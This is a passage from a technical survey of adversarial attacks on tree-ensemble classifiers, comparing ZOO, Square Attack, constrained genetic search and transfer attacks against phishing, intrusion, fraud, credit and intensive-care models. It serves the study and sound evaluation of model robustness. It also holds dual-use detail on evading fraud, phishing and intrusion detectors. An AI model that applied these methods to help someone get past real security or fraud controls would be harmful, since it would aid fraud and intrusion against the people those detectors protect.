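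Deciding whether an ensemble has a glitch above a given magnitude is NP-complete, even for trees of depth four. Chandra and colleagues adapt the exact program for adversarial inputs by giving it a copy of the variables for each of the three inputs and leaving all three free. The solver found the largest glitch in a model with 500 trees of depth five and 21 features in 74 minutes. It reached its time limit of 83 minutes on a model with 302 trees of depth eight and on two models each with 1,000 trees and more than 350 features. When it reaches the limit, the solver still returns the best glitch it has found.

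Finding any glitch above a small magnitude was easier, and took under two minutes for one 1,000-tree model and about seven minutes for the 302-tree model. The search on the other 1,000-tree model again ran out of time. Chandra and colleagues say their tool can handle most models with up to 1,000 trees, depth eight and hundreds of features in about an hour and a half. But their 1,000-tree models were only four or five levels deep, so they did not test a model that reached all three limits at once.

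## Phishing and intrusion detectors that looked safe under the wrong attack

Exact solvers and leaf-tuple attacks use the trees' structure directly. Some security studies instead test tree ensembles with attacks written for neural networks, and the choice of attack can completely change the result. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarey, July 2026) tested attacks on random forests and XGBoost boosted trees using four security datasets. On phishing data, the boosted trees seemed almost immune to the ZOO attack, but Square Attack fooled them on most inputs.

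### How ZOO and Square Attack search

Both are score-based attacks. ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimisation, estimates the gradient that it cannot see. It changes one feature slightly and measures how much the loss changes:

$$\hat g_j = \frac{L(x + h\,e_j) - L(x)}{h}.$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $e_j$ is a change to feature $j$ alone, and $h$ is the size of the finite-difference step. Rajhans and Khawarey's version of the attack then moves each feature in the direction of the sign of its estimate.

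Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, designed the attack for neural networks that classify images. They measured the score on both sides of the current value and set $h$ to 0.0001 in all their experiments, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. They noted that the method could in principle work on any classifier that returns scores. However, its theory assumes a smooth function, and a tree ensemble's score is not smooth.

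Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search instead of estimating a gradient. At each step, it picks a random square of pixels and moves them to the edge of the perturbation budget. It keeps the change if this reduces the correct class's margin over the highest-scoring other class, and otherwise discards it. The squares shrink as the search goes on. Because each trial uses the whole budget, the attack can cross a tree's thresholds in the same way as the Cube attack.

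The main difference is that Cube changes a random set of features instead of a square. Column order in a table is usually arbitrary, so a "square" is just a block of features that happen to be next to each other.

### Averaging accuracy over budgets

Rajhans and Khawarey summarise each test with a Robustness Index, which they introduced in *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (2026). It is the average accuracy under attack over all budgets up to a maximum:

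$$RI = \frac{1}{\epsilon_{\max}} \int_0^{\epsilon_{\max}} \mathrm{Acc}(\epsilon)\, d\epsilon.$$

They rescale every feature to have a standard deviation of 1, then approximate the integral from ten budgets between 0 and 0.3. The largest budget therefore lets an attack move each feature by up to 0.3 standard deviations.

The index makes it easy to compare attacks, but very different models can get the same score. A model that is 98% accurate up to a budget of 0.15 and always wrong beyond it scores about 0.49, the same as a model that is 49% accurate at every budget. The index also counts false alarms the same as missed attacks, although an intruder cares only about missed attacks.

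### Results on four datasets

The phishing dataset has 10,000 web addresses with 48 features each. The other three contain records of network traffic: UNSW-NB15 with 43 features, NF-ToN-IoT with 10, and HIKARI-2021, which covers encrypted traffic, with 83. The third attack is the label-only HopSkipJump. The last three columns give the Robustness Index, and a lower value means a stronger attack:

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy without attack | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
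|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.517 | 0.482 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
| HIKARI-2021 | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.619 | 0.492 |
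| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |

XGBoost looks more robust than the random forest on all four datasets under ZOO, but it is less robust on three of them under Square Attack. A security team that tested only with ZOO would choose XGBoost every time, even on the phishing data, where Square Attack fools it far more often than the random forest.

On the phishing data, ZOO used 980 queries per input, in 20 rounds of one query per feature plus one more. Square Attack used only 150, so a lack of queries does not explain ZOO's failure.

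Rajhans and Khawarey repeated the comparison with five random seeds, which changed the training data, the models and the test inputs. The average gap between XGBoost's index under ZOO and under Square Attack was 0.575 on phishing, 0.534 on UNSW-NB15, 0.541 on NF-ToN-IoT and 0.537 on HIKARI-2021, with a standard deviation of at most 0.035. The table's phishing gap of 0.618 is somewhat larger than the five-seed average, but the contrast clearly does not depend on a single run.

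### Is ZOO's failure intrinsic to trees?

Rajhans and Khawarey conclude that ZOO fails on XGBoost because XGBoost's score is piecewise constant, and that more computation would not help. When they raised the share of features ZOO could probe from 12% to 100%, XGBoost's index on phishing data stayed at 0.970, while the random forest's fell from 0.957 to 0.926. When they increased the number of steps from 20 to 200, XGBoost's index stayed at 0.920, while the forest's fell from 0.843 to 0.820.

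On UNSW-NB15, however, probing more features lowered XGBoost's index from 0.964 to 0.852. Part of ZOO's weakness there was a shortage of queries.

Neither test varied $h$, the size of the finite difference, although it is the setting most likely to matter, and the paper does not give its value. Suppose a model has 100 thresholds on one feature, spread evenly over four standard deviations, or one every 0.04 standard deviations. An increase of 0.0001 crosses a threshold 0.25% of the time, and an increase of 0.04 always does. If no probe crosses a threshold, every estimate is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Repeating the same probes from the same point gives the same zeros, so a flat result over 200 steps is not surprising.

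The random forest results also count against the claim. Rajhans and Khawarey attribute ZOO's partial success on forests to smoother boundaries, but a forest's score is piecewise constant too. If flat regions alone defeated ZOO, it would fail on both models. A likelier explanation is that the forests' deeper trees have more thresholds, so a small change to a feature is more likely to cross one. On phishing data, each forest tree could have 12 levels and up to 4,095 tests, while each XGBoost tree could have only 6 levels and up to 63 tests.

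The number of features does not explain the pattern either. Rajhans and Khawarey suggest that ZOO works better on forests when there are fewer features, citing an index of 0.949 on UNSW-NB15. But their main table lists 0.806 for that test, and the forest's lowest index under ZOO is on HIKARI-2021, which has the most features.

ZOO can also become more effective against XGBoost without any change to the attack. After Rajhans and Khawarey retrained the phishing model on Square Attack examples, the model's index under ZOO fell from 0.977 to 0.928, even though its score was still piecewise constant.

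More evidence comes from SHAP, a method that divides a model's score among the input features. They used it to measure how much each attack changed the apparent reasons for a prediction. For a tree ensemble, these contributions change only when the input crosses a threshold. ZOO's inputs changed XGBoost's explanations considerably but left most labels unchanged, so they crossed thresholds, but mostly in directions that didn't affect the label.

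They summarise this in an Explainability Stability Index, one minus the average change in the explanations relative to the change at the largest budget. If the change grows steadily with the budget, the index is 0.5. With ten budgets, its minimum is 0.056, provided the change never shrinks as the budget grows. XGBoost scored exactly this minimum on HIKARI-2021 under ZOO, so its explanations changed as much at a budget of 0.033 as at 0.3. This suggests that many thresholds lay within 0.033 of the original values, where a finite difference of that size could have found them.

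The same index is less useful for comparing models, because it doesn't reflect how large the changes are. Under Square Attack on HIKARI-2021, XGBoost scored as more stable than the forest even though its explanations changed about ten times as much.

Larger finite differences work on at least some trees. With $h$ set to 0.25 on pixels from 0 to 1, ZOO lowers the accuracy of a ten-tree random forest on 200 handwritten digits from 59.5% to 35%. But ZOO changes one feature at a time, so even with a larger $h$ it can miss two changes that only work together. The version in the formula also tests only increases, so it cannot detect a threshold just below the current value. The decisive experiment would be to run ZOO on the same XGBoost models with several values of $h$, from 0.0001 up to the full budget.

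Rajhans and Khawarey did run this kind of test for another attack. On a small neural network, projected gradient descent had seemed weaker than the fast gradient sign method, although it should normally be stronger. They varied its step size and found that this setting caused the problem. On UNSW-NB15, the network's index fell from 0.761 with steps of 0.01 to 0.679 with steps of 0.05, below the 0.713 for the fast gradient sign method. Ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by at most 0.1, which is only a third of the largest budget. This is a simpler explanation than theirs, which is clipping at the edge of the budget.

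### How much the Square Attack figures show

Rajhans and Khawarey say that Square Attack reveals the models' true vulnerability, but its results are only upper bounds on robustness, and they ran it with only 150 queries. Andriushchenko and colleagues used 10,000 queries per input, the usual limit in their field, and 20,000 queries with 50 restarts on networks trained to resist attack. With 150, the attack may have run out of queries on some inputs before it could succeed. This matters most for the random forest on phishing data, because its index of 0.793 may reflect either real robustness or too short a search.

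HopSkipJump was restricted even further, to 8 iterations with 20 samples each, far below its usual number of queries per step. Its weak results on the larger datasets are therefore poor evidence of what an attacker who sees only labels could do.

The samples were also small, with 300 test inputs for ZOO and Square Attack and 120 for HopSkipJump. Chance can shift an accuracy near 50% by about 6 percentage points with 300 inputs and about 9 with 120. The large gaps for XGBoost are much bigger than this, but the forest's difference between 0.805 and 0.793 on phishing data could be due to chance.

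An attack that uses the trees' structure would have shown how much Square Attack missed. Zhang and colleagues compared the Cube attack with the smallest possible adversarial changes to inputs of random forests on nine tasks. Cube's average $L_\infty$ change was 4% above the minimum on forest cover types but 140% above it on breast cancer data. The leaf-tuple attack stayed within 17% of the minimum on every task and took less than 0.1 seconds per input. It could therefore process 300 inputs in under half a minute, so computing time probably didn't prevent this comparison.

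The attacks could also change every feature independently. Rajhans and Khawarey acknowledge that this can create traffic records that no real connection could produce, such as one whose byte count does not fit its number of packets. The problem is more basic in the phishing data, whose features they describe as having two or three possible values, although they later mention some with a wide range. A yes-or-no feature has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so its two values are at least two standard deviations apart. A budget of 0.3 therefore cannot turn a yes into a no, only into a value such as 0.9, which a detector that computes its features from a web page would never receive.

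The reported indexes could make the models look more robust to a real attacker than they are if the search was weak, or less robust if the attack used impossible inputs. They are better evidence for comparing ZOO with Square Attack, since both had the same freedom to change features.

### The argument for trees as a defence

A month earlier, Zaman and Shahzad (2026), in *SHIELD-IDS*, had presented the missing gradient as a strength. They started from an intrusion detector that chose among a random forest, a support vector machine, a logistic regression and a neural network, and added the boosted-tree models XGBoost and LightGBM. They argue that boosted trees have zero gradients almost everywhere, so an attacker learns little from the gradients. The new system also screens out unusual records, smooths the features and has the six models vote.

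Zaman and Shahzad's experiment did not test the argument, because no attack targeted the boosted trees. They computed fast-gradient examples against the neural network and ZOO examples against the random forest. Running ZOO against the boosted trees would not have settled the question either, given how it failed on XGBoost in Rajhans and Khawarey's tests.

The measured benefit is also doubtful. On attacked records from one dataset, the neural network alone was 72.0% accurate and the full system 84.5%. Zaman and Shahzad call this a gain of 17.4 percentage points, but it is 12.5 points, or 17.4% in relative terms. The undefended support vector machine was more accurate than the full system, at 86.5%, but its precision and F1 score match to four digits those of a classifier that gives every record the same label. The defence was therefore less accurate on these records than always choosing the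 more common label.

Combining different models may still help against an attacker who prepares inputs for only one of them. But a zero gradient only makes adversarial inputs harder to find, as gradient masking does in neural networks.

Research on neural networks had already shown how misleading it can be to test with the wrong attack. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference that year. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or otherwise useless to an attacker. New attacks defeated six of those seven completely and one partly.

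One of these defences, thermometer encoding, works much like the thresholds in a tree. It replaces each pixel with yes-or-no answers to questions such as whether the brightness exceeds 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, so the gradient is useless for the same reason as in a tree. Under the original attack, a network with this encoding kept 50% accuracy on small colour photographs at a budget of 0.031. Accuracy fell to 0% when Athalye and colleagues replaced the steps with a smooth slope to compute the gradient, leaving the network unchanged.

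They also list warning signs that a gradient attack is failing for the wrong reason, such as when a larger budget barely increases its success or when an attack without gradients does better. ZOO's results on XGBoost show both signs. Andriushchenko and colleagues had also warned in 2019 that attacks that estimate gradients from finite differences can fail in the same way as attacks that compute them.

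Other tests of intrusion detectors give conflicting results on how robust trees are. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), a random forest's accuracy fell from 99.98% to 26.8% on fast-gradient examples with a budget of only 0.01. The forest has no useful gradient, so the examples were presumably generated using another model. Zaro's certificates for trees covered almost all malicious traffic, but the attacker could change only some features.

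Zaro's trees therefore have the kind of evidence that the SHIELD-IDS argument lacks. In the same experiments, a gradient attack made a neural network look safer than it was. At the larger budget, a transformer still detected 82.4% of malicious traffic under projected gradient descent, but only 66.7% under SimBA, a score-based search that changes one feature at a time and does not use gradients.

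## Credit, phishing and intensive-care models attacked under realistic constraints

Rajhans and Khawarey's attacks changed every feature independently, so some of the inputs that fooled their phishing detectors could not have come from any web page. This problem is rare with image classifiers, because a slightly altered image is still an image. A row in a table describes a loan, a patient or a network connection, and if its values are changed arbitrarily, the row may describe one that could not exist.

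### What distance leaves out

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, give the example of a fraud detector that uses a payment's amount and the device that sent it. Raising the amount from $200 to $201 is clearly a small change, but it is unclear whether switching from an Android phone to an iPhone is small or large. The distance assigned to the switch depends on how the developer encoded the categories. One-hot encoding gives each category its own column, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others. Changing the device then changes two columns by 1, an $L_2$ distance of about 1.41 for any pair of devices. If the developer had numbered the devices 1, 2 and 3 instead, the first and third would be twice as far apart as the first and second.

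Counts, such as the number of slashes in a web address, must be whole numbers, and a total must change when one of its parts does.

Researchers disagree about what a good attack on tabular data should minimise. In *TabAttackBench*, He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) want attacks to be imperceptible, meaning that the new row stays close to the original, changes few features and fits the data's statistical distribution. Kireev and colleagues argued three years earlier that imperceptibility is poorly defined for such data and often irrelevant. For example, a fraudster who gets a $2,000 payment past a detector does not care whether it looks different from a $200 one.

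The answer depends partly on whether a person checks the model's decisions. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, cite earlier work with a major bank in which imperceptibility still mattered, because staff could catch a strange application that had fooled the model. If nobody looks, the attacker's costs are probably the better measure. In both cases the altered record must be possible, and Simonetto and colleagues use four types of feature constraint to define what is possible:

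- Immutability constraints list the features that the attacker cannot change. In their credit data, these are the 19 features that the lender controls.
- Boundaries set the lowest and highest value of each feature.
- Types state whether a feature is continuous, a whole number or a category.
- Relationships link several features. For example, the hostname in a web address cannot be longer than the whole address.

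With $\Omega$ for the full set of constraints, the attacker may choose any change in

$$\Delta(x) = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon \ \text{ and } \ x+\delta \text{ satisfies } \Omega\}.$$

### A loan record with linked fields

The monthly instalment on a fixed-rate loan follows from the amount $A$, the monthly interest rate $r$ and the number of months $n$:

$$\text{instalment} = A\,\frac{r(1+r)^n}{(1+r)^n - 1}.$$

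A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of 332.14. Suppose a boosted-tree model refuses this loan but would approve it if the amount were below 9,500. An attack that changes only the amount, to 9,000, produces an impossible record, because the instalment is still listed as 332.14 when it should be 298.93.

If the record also lists the instalment as a share of the applicant's monthly income, that feature has to change too. With an income of 3,000, the share falls from 11.1% to 10.0%. The applicant has only decided to borrow less, but the $L_0$ distance is 3. The linked changes can also undo the attack. If another tree in the ensemble raises the risk score for instalments below 300, the attack may fail with the valid record even though it succeeded with the impossible one.

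A penalty function guides an attack's search towards valid records by measuring how badly a record breaks each constraint. The penalty is zero when the record satisfies the constraint. For the loan with only its amount changed, the penalty could be the error in the instalment, which is 33.21.

### The genetic search MOEVA

*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021) introduced a genetic search called MOEVA that uses such penalties. A genetic search keeps a population of altered records. In each round it creates new records by combining parts of existing ones and making random changes, then keeps the most promising for the next round. MOEVA judges each record on three objectives, all of which it tries to minimise:

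1. the probability that the model gives to the correct class
2. the distance from the original record
3. the sum of the penalties for broken constraints

Adding the three into one number would force the evaluator to decide in advance how much each is worth. A multi-objective search can instead keep records that are good in different ways. Take these three candidates for the same original:

| Candidate | Probability of correct class | Distance | Penalty |
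|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.3 | 33 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |

The search can drop C because B is better on two objectives and equal on the third. A fools the model but is impossible, while B is possible but does not fool the model. Since neither is better on every objective, the search can keep both, and a later round may combine them into a valid record that the model mislabels.

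Simonetto and colleagues ran MOEVA for 100 rounds on each record they attacked, generating 100 candidate records per round, or about 10,000 in total. The search needs only the model's scores, so it works on tree ensembles as well as neural networks.

### Adding a gradient stage

The Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) saves time by trying a gradient attack first. It runs MOEVA only on the records for which the gradient attack finds no valid adversarial input. The first stage, CAPGD, is a version of projected gradient descent that subtracts the penalties from the loss it tries to raise:

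$$L'(x) = L(x, y) - \sum_{i} \text{penalty}(x, \omega_i),$$

where $\omega_i$ is one constraint. After each step, a repair operation recalculates every feature that a formula defines, as the instalment formula does for loans. CAPGD also halves its step size when the loss stops improving, and it starts once from the original record and once from a random point within the budget.

How an attack handles the constraints greatly affects its success. Simonetto and colleagues tested five neural networks on four datasets. LowProFool, a gradient attack that ignores the constraints, produced valid adversarial inputs for only 3 records across all the tests. An earlier gradient attack with penalties produced them for 132, and CAPGD for more than 6,700. On credit data, TabNet's robust accuracy under CAPGD was 6.3% with the repair step and 30.4% without it.

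Constraints can also make a gradient attack fail on a model with usable gradients. One of the four datasets, on botnet traffic, has 756 features and 360 constraints. On this dataset, CAPGD did not lower the accuracy of any of the five networks, but MOEVA lowered TabNet's accuracy from 96.1% to zero.

Tree ensembles have no useful gradient, so CAPGD cannot run on them. CAA therefore uses only MOEVA when applied to a random forest or boosted trees.

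### Results for nine models

Djilani and colleagues applied CAA to two tree ensembles, five neural networks and two tabular foundation models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL. They took three datasets from an existing benchmark suite:

| Task | Features | Constraints between features | Positive class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 28 | 9, non-linear | loans not repaid |
| Phishing | 63 | 14 | phishing addresses |
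| Intensive care | 186 | 31, linear | patients who die |

Simonetto and colleagues used a perturbation budget of 0.5, measured in $L_2$. If every feature runs from 0 to 1, an attacker can move one feature by half its range or 25 features by a tenth of theirs. Changing a category under plain one-hot encoding would exceed the budget, because that change alone is a distance of 1.41.

Robust accuracy in this study is recall on the positive class, meaning the share of phishing addresses, bad loans or deaths that the model still detects. The table gives it in percent, before and after the attack:

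| Model | Credit | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 67.9 → 10.3 | 97.4 → 16.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
| Random forest | 64.6 → 27.5 | 95.9 → 48.3 | 49.3 → 11.0 |
| STG (network) | 66.0 → 52.6 | 93.3 → 56.9 | 77.6 → 63.6 |
| VIME (network) | 67.1 → 2.8 | 92.5 → 47.1 | 72.3 → 50.3 |
| TabTransformer (network) | 70.2 → 5.6 | 93.6 → 8.3 | 75.5 → 46.0 |
| RLN (network) | 68.1 → 0.0 | 94.4 → 10.6 | 77.5 → 60.9 |
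| TabNet (network) | 67.5 → 0.3 | 93.4 → 9.1 | 79.7 → 5.5 |
| TabPFNv2 (foundation) | 59.7 → 9.0 | 97.1 → 25.2 | 70.7 → 30.8 |
| TabICL (foundation) | 59.6 → 10.2 | 96.7 → 20.2 | 75.5 → 30.5 |

XGBoost lost about 85% of its correct detections on credit, 83% on phishing and 56% on intensive care. The foundation models ended up within about nine percentage points of XGBoost on every task, so replacing it with one of them would have made little difference to robustness. STG, a neural network, was the most robust model on every task, but some other networks detected almost nothing, so the choice of network mattered more than the choice between networks and trees.

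The random forest ranked second on credit and phishing but second to last on intensive care, partly because it detected only 49.3% of deaths before any attack. On the clean data, it also had the highest Matthews correlation coefficient of the nine models, a measure that accounts for both false alarms and missed cases. Its low recall therefore probably reflects a high threshold for predicting death. Lowering the threshold would raise recall both before and after the attack but also cause more false alarms. Zaro's comparison of intrusion detectors avoided this problem by setting every model to the same false-alarm rate.

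The intensive-care task also has no obvious attacker, since few people would gain from making a dying patient look likely to survive. Its results are therefore more useful for comparing models than for predicting a threat.

### How strong the attack on trees was

The networks faced both a gradient attack and MOEVA, while the trees faced only MOEVA. In earlier tests, Simonetto and colleagues ran MOEVA alone on the same five types of network, with almost the same accuracy before the attack. On phishing, the networks kept between 17.5% and 58.2% accuracy, so all five did at least slightly better than XGBoost, which kept 16.3%. Under the full attack, three of the five fall below XGBoost, but its apparent advantage over them comes entirely from the gradient stage, which it never faced.

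The tree results are upper bounds on robustness, and at least one is far too high. When Djilani and colleagues attacked the random forest with inputs built against the VIME network, its recall on the credit dataset fell to 6.5%, compared with 27.5% when they attacked the forest directly with MOEVA. MOEVA had therefore missed valid adversarial inputs for at least a fifth of the bad loans.

The trees were attacked for only 100 rounds, and a longer search might have found more adversarial inputs. On botnet traffic, two networks that kept 94.0% and 40.8% accuracy after 100 rounds of MOEVA fell to zero after 1,000. Extra rounds lowered robust accuracy in only 4 of the 20 combinations of network and dataset that Simonetto and colleagues tried, but without longer runs on the trees, it is hard to know how many inputs the search missed.

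The search can also find fewer successful attacks when the budget is larger. STG's robust accuracy on credit was 38.5% at a budget of 1 and 48.9% at a budget of 5. The larger budget allows every change that the smaller one does, so true robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget. The larger space was probably harder to search.

Kantchelian and colleagues' exact program could have checked some of the tree results. The intensive-care constraints are linear, and the phishing constraints are either linear or simple if-then rules, such as requiring a slash in any address that contains "http". An integer program can express both kinds. The $L_2$ budget would slow the solver down, but a sample of inputs would be enough to show how much MOEVA misses. Credit is harder because its constraints are non-linear, but the instalment formula becomes linear once the interest rate and loan length are fixed,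 so a solver could treat each loan length as a separate problem.

### Counting the attacker's costs and gains

Feature constraints determine which records are possible but not which ones are worth creating. Kireev and colleagues therefore replace distance with the money that an attacker would have to spend. They also count the gain $g$ from a successful attack, and define its utility as

$$u(x') = g(x') - c(x, x'),$$

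where $c(x, x')$ is the cost of turning record $x$ into $x'$. A cost-bounded attacker spends up to a fixed limit on every record. A utility-bounded attacker goes ahead only if the profit reaches a chosen minimum, so they spend more on records that are worth more.

The fraud dataset has about 600,000 card transactions, and the attacker's gain is the payment amount. The attacker can change the device type for $0.10, the email domain for $0.20 and the card type for $20. Getting a new card makes no sense for a $15 payment but is a minor expense for a $2,000 one.

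The attack changes one feature at a time, each time choosing the change that raises the desired class's score most per dollar. This method does not always find the cheapest set of changes. For example, it may change the device and the email domain first and then still need a new card, which would have been enough on its own.

Kireev and colleagues compared this greedy attack with an exact search for the cheapest successful change. Across all their models, at least half of the greedy attacks cost the minimum. The average was 1.8 times the minimum, and a few attacks cost more than 100 times the minimum. The attack also works on tree ensembles because it replaces whole categories.

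The targets were XGBoost, TabNet and a logistic regression. With a spending limit of $10, the attack's average success rate across the three was 45%. That limit rules out a new card, so each of these attacks cost at most 30 cents. With a limit of $30, which is enough for all three changes, the average was 57%. XGBoost was the most accurate of the three models, at 83%, but when the attacker took gains into account, successful attacks on it still earned up to about $200 each, roughly as much as those on TabNet.

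A second dataset covers about 300,000 applications for home loans. The attacker can change 28 of the 33 features, at prices from $0.10 for the hour of the application to $1,000 for the applicant's level of education. Raising an outside credit score from $x$ to $x'$, where the maximum is 1, costs

$$10{,}000 \times \log_2\frac{1-x}{1-x'}$$

dollars. Going from 0.5 to 0.75 therefore costs $10,000, and so does going from 0.9 to 0.95, although the first change is five times as large in any of the usual distances. Average profits ran to hundreds of thousands of dollars, but only because Kireev and colleagues count the whole loan as gain. They also chose many of the prices for illustration, and a bank would need its own estimates before it could rely on such a test.

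A simple baseline defence, which works for any type of model, is to blank out every feature that the attacker can change. The resulting model cannot be fooled under the assumed rules. Average accuracy fell from 75.5% to 68.5% on fraud and from 68.0% to 55.6% on home loans. On a third dataset, of Twitter bots, it fell only from 77.5% to 77.3%, so a developer could drop those features with almost no loss of accuracy. A more complicated defence is worth having only if it is more accurate than this baseline.

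Other researchers have trained trees to account for the attacker's costs. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) reports that this made one model for detecting Twitter spam 10.6 times as robust against an attacker who adapts to the defence. Kireev and colleagues object that earlier work on trees, including this paper, limits how much each feature can change separately. Such limits ignore the way a real attacker's costs add up, so changing twenty features counts as no more costly than changing one.

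Their own tests leave out linked features for simplicity. CAA handles linked features but measures changes by distance instead of cost. An evaluator could combine the two by using cost as MOEVA's second objective, since a genetic search does not need the objective to be a distance.

### Malware detectors

An attack on a malware detector must also leave the altered file able to run and do what it did before. One widely used tree-based detector is the LightGBM model released with EMBER, a dataset of features extracted from Windows programs. The features summarise the file, for instance by how often each byte value occurs, and a set of summary values may not correspond to any working program. An attack that changes only these values can therefore make the detector look easier to fool than it is. Djilani and colleagues warn that models may also be less robust to real attacks on malware than tests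 on feature values suggest. One reason is that a change with no effect on a program's behaviour can still move its features well outside a small perturbation budget. An evasion rate for such a detector is therefore informative only if the evaluator has rebuilt each altered file, confirmed that it still works and counted every broken file as a failed attack.

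## Which attacks transfer between neural networks and trees

The attacks on trees in the previous sections required either the trees themselves or their outputs on many queries. A transfer attack requires only a surrogate model trained on similar data. If the surrogate is a neural network, the attacker can follow its gradient even though the target has none.

In the earlier example with two stumps, the ensemble labels the point $(0.49, 0.2)$ negative, and its gradient there is zero. Suppose the attacker trains a logistic regression as a surrogate, and it predicts the positive class when $x_1 + x_2$ exceeds 0.72. The surrogate's gradient points towards higher values of both features, so the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 0.05 moves the point to $(0.54, 0.25)$. The sum is now 0.79, so the surrogate predicts the positive class. The move also takes $x_1$ past the first stump's threshold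 of 0.50, which changes the ensemble's label to positive.

The reverse attack, from the stumps to the logistic regression, does not transfer. The smallest change that flips the stumps' prediction raises $x_1$ to 0.50, which brings the sum to only 0.70, so the logistic regression's prediction stays the same.

### The first comparison across model families

In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) trained five kinds of classifier on handwritten digits: a neural network, a logistic regression, a decision tree, a support vector machine (here a linear classifier with the widest possible margin between classes) and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training image. They built adversarial images against each model and tested them on the others.

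The support vector machine misclassified 91.4% of the adversarial images crafted using logistic regression, and the decision tree misclassified 87.4%. The tree was the easiest target, with misclassification rates from 47.2% to 89.3% depending on the surrogate model used to craft the images. The neural network was the hardest, with rates from 0.8% to 38.3%. A majority vote of all five models misclassified up to 44.1%.

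These rates include images that the target would have misclassified without an attack. The attacks also differed in size. To fool the tree, Papernot and colleagues looked for a nearby leaf with a different label and changed only the features on the path to it. The average $L_1$ change was 1.05% for the tree, compared with 11.5% for images built on the neural network, the logistic regression or the support vector machine. They could not adjust the tree attack to make equally large changes, so we can't tell from this experiment whether trees make poor surrogates.

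In a second experiment, the attacker could ask the target for labels. The attacker gets labels for 100 images and trains a surrogate on them, then shifts each image in a direction that changes the surrogate's output quickly, gets labels for the shifted images and retrains. Each round doubles the number of images, so three rounds take 800 queries. Adversarial images made with a logistic regression surrogate fooled a classifier hosted by Amazon 96.2% of the time and one hosted by Google 88.9% of the time. Amazon's model turned out to be a logistic regression too.

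The decision tree was the hardest model to imitate. After nine rounds, a neural surrogate agreed with it on 62.8% of test images, versus 78% to 82% for the other four targets. Yet the tree had been the easiest to fool in the first experiment. Although the surrogates in that experiment learned from the original training data instead of the target's labels, the contrast suggests that an attacker can fool a tree without an accurate copy of it.

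### Gradient alignment, and why it does not cover trees

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived what a transferred attack achieves when both models are smooth. Let $g$ be the gradient of the target's loss and $\hat g$ that of the surrogate's. For a small $L_2$ budget $\epsilon$, the attack on the surrogate raises the target's loss by about

$$\Delta \ell \approx \epsilon\,\frac{\hat g^\top g}{\|\hat g\|_2} = \epsilon\,\|g\|_2 \cos\theta,$$

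where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. A direct attack would raise it by $\epsilon\,\|g\|_2$. If the cosine is 0.4, the transferred attack is therefore 40% as effective. Transfer also depends on how much the surrogate's loss varies with the sample it was trained on, because an attack that exploits an accident of one sample is unlikely to work elsewhere. In tests on the digits 8 and 9, simple, strongly regularised surrogates worked best on average. They worked almost as well with a fifth of the training data.

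Most surrogates fooled the random forests with small changes, even though the formula predicts no transfer to a tree ensemble, where $g$ is zero almost everywhere. Demontis and colleagues inspected the trees and found one that tested whether a pixel's brightness was above 0.002. The attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Training places thresholds at or near values that occur in the data, so if a pixel is almost always black in one class, the threshold may lie just above black. An $L_2$ attack changes nearly every pixel a little, so it is likely to cross some threshold in every tree.

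The same forests were much more robust on Android malware. Each app was described by 5,000 yes-or-no features, and the attacker could add up to 30 of them. Changing so few features probably leaves many of the trees unaffected. Forests were also robust to poisoned training data crafted to attack other models, though Demontis and colleagues knew of no direct poisoning attack on forests for comparison.

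Recent work in other fields also finds that trees are vulnerable to attacks built on models with gradients. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) reports that examples built on a logistic regression had a 94% success rate against a random forest that detects card fraud. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, examples built on a convolutional network reduced the accuracy of the intrusion-detecting forest to 26.8%. In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026), images built to fool a neural network also reduced the accuracy of a decision tree and other classifiers by between 16.6% and 59.1% in relative terms. These classifiers used only hand-designed summaries of the edges in each image.

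### Nine models on credit, phishing and intensive-care data

The broadest recent comparison comes from Djilani and colleagues, who saved the adversarial records from their Constrained Adaptive Attack on each of nine models and tried them on the other eight. The table gives the percentage of positive cases (bad loans, phishing addresses or deaths) that the two tree models still detected:

| Attack built on | Forest, credit | XGBoost, credit | Forest, phishing | XGBoost, phishing | Forest, intensive care | XGBoost, intensive care |
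|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 64.6 | 67.9 | 95.9 | 97.4 | 49.3 | 80.4 |
| The target itself | 27.5 | 10.3 | 48.3 | 16.3 | 11.0 | 35.7 |
| The other tree model | 39.2 | 42.1 | 78.8 | 63.0 | 33.6 | 72.3 |
| VIME (network) | 6.5 | 10.2 | 80.5 | 72.9 | 42.6 | 66.5 |
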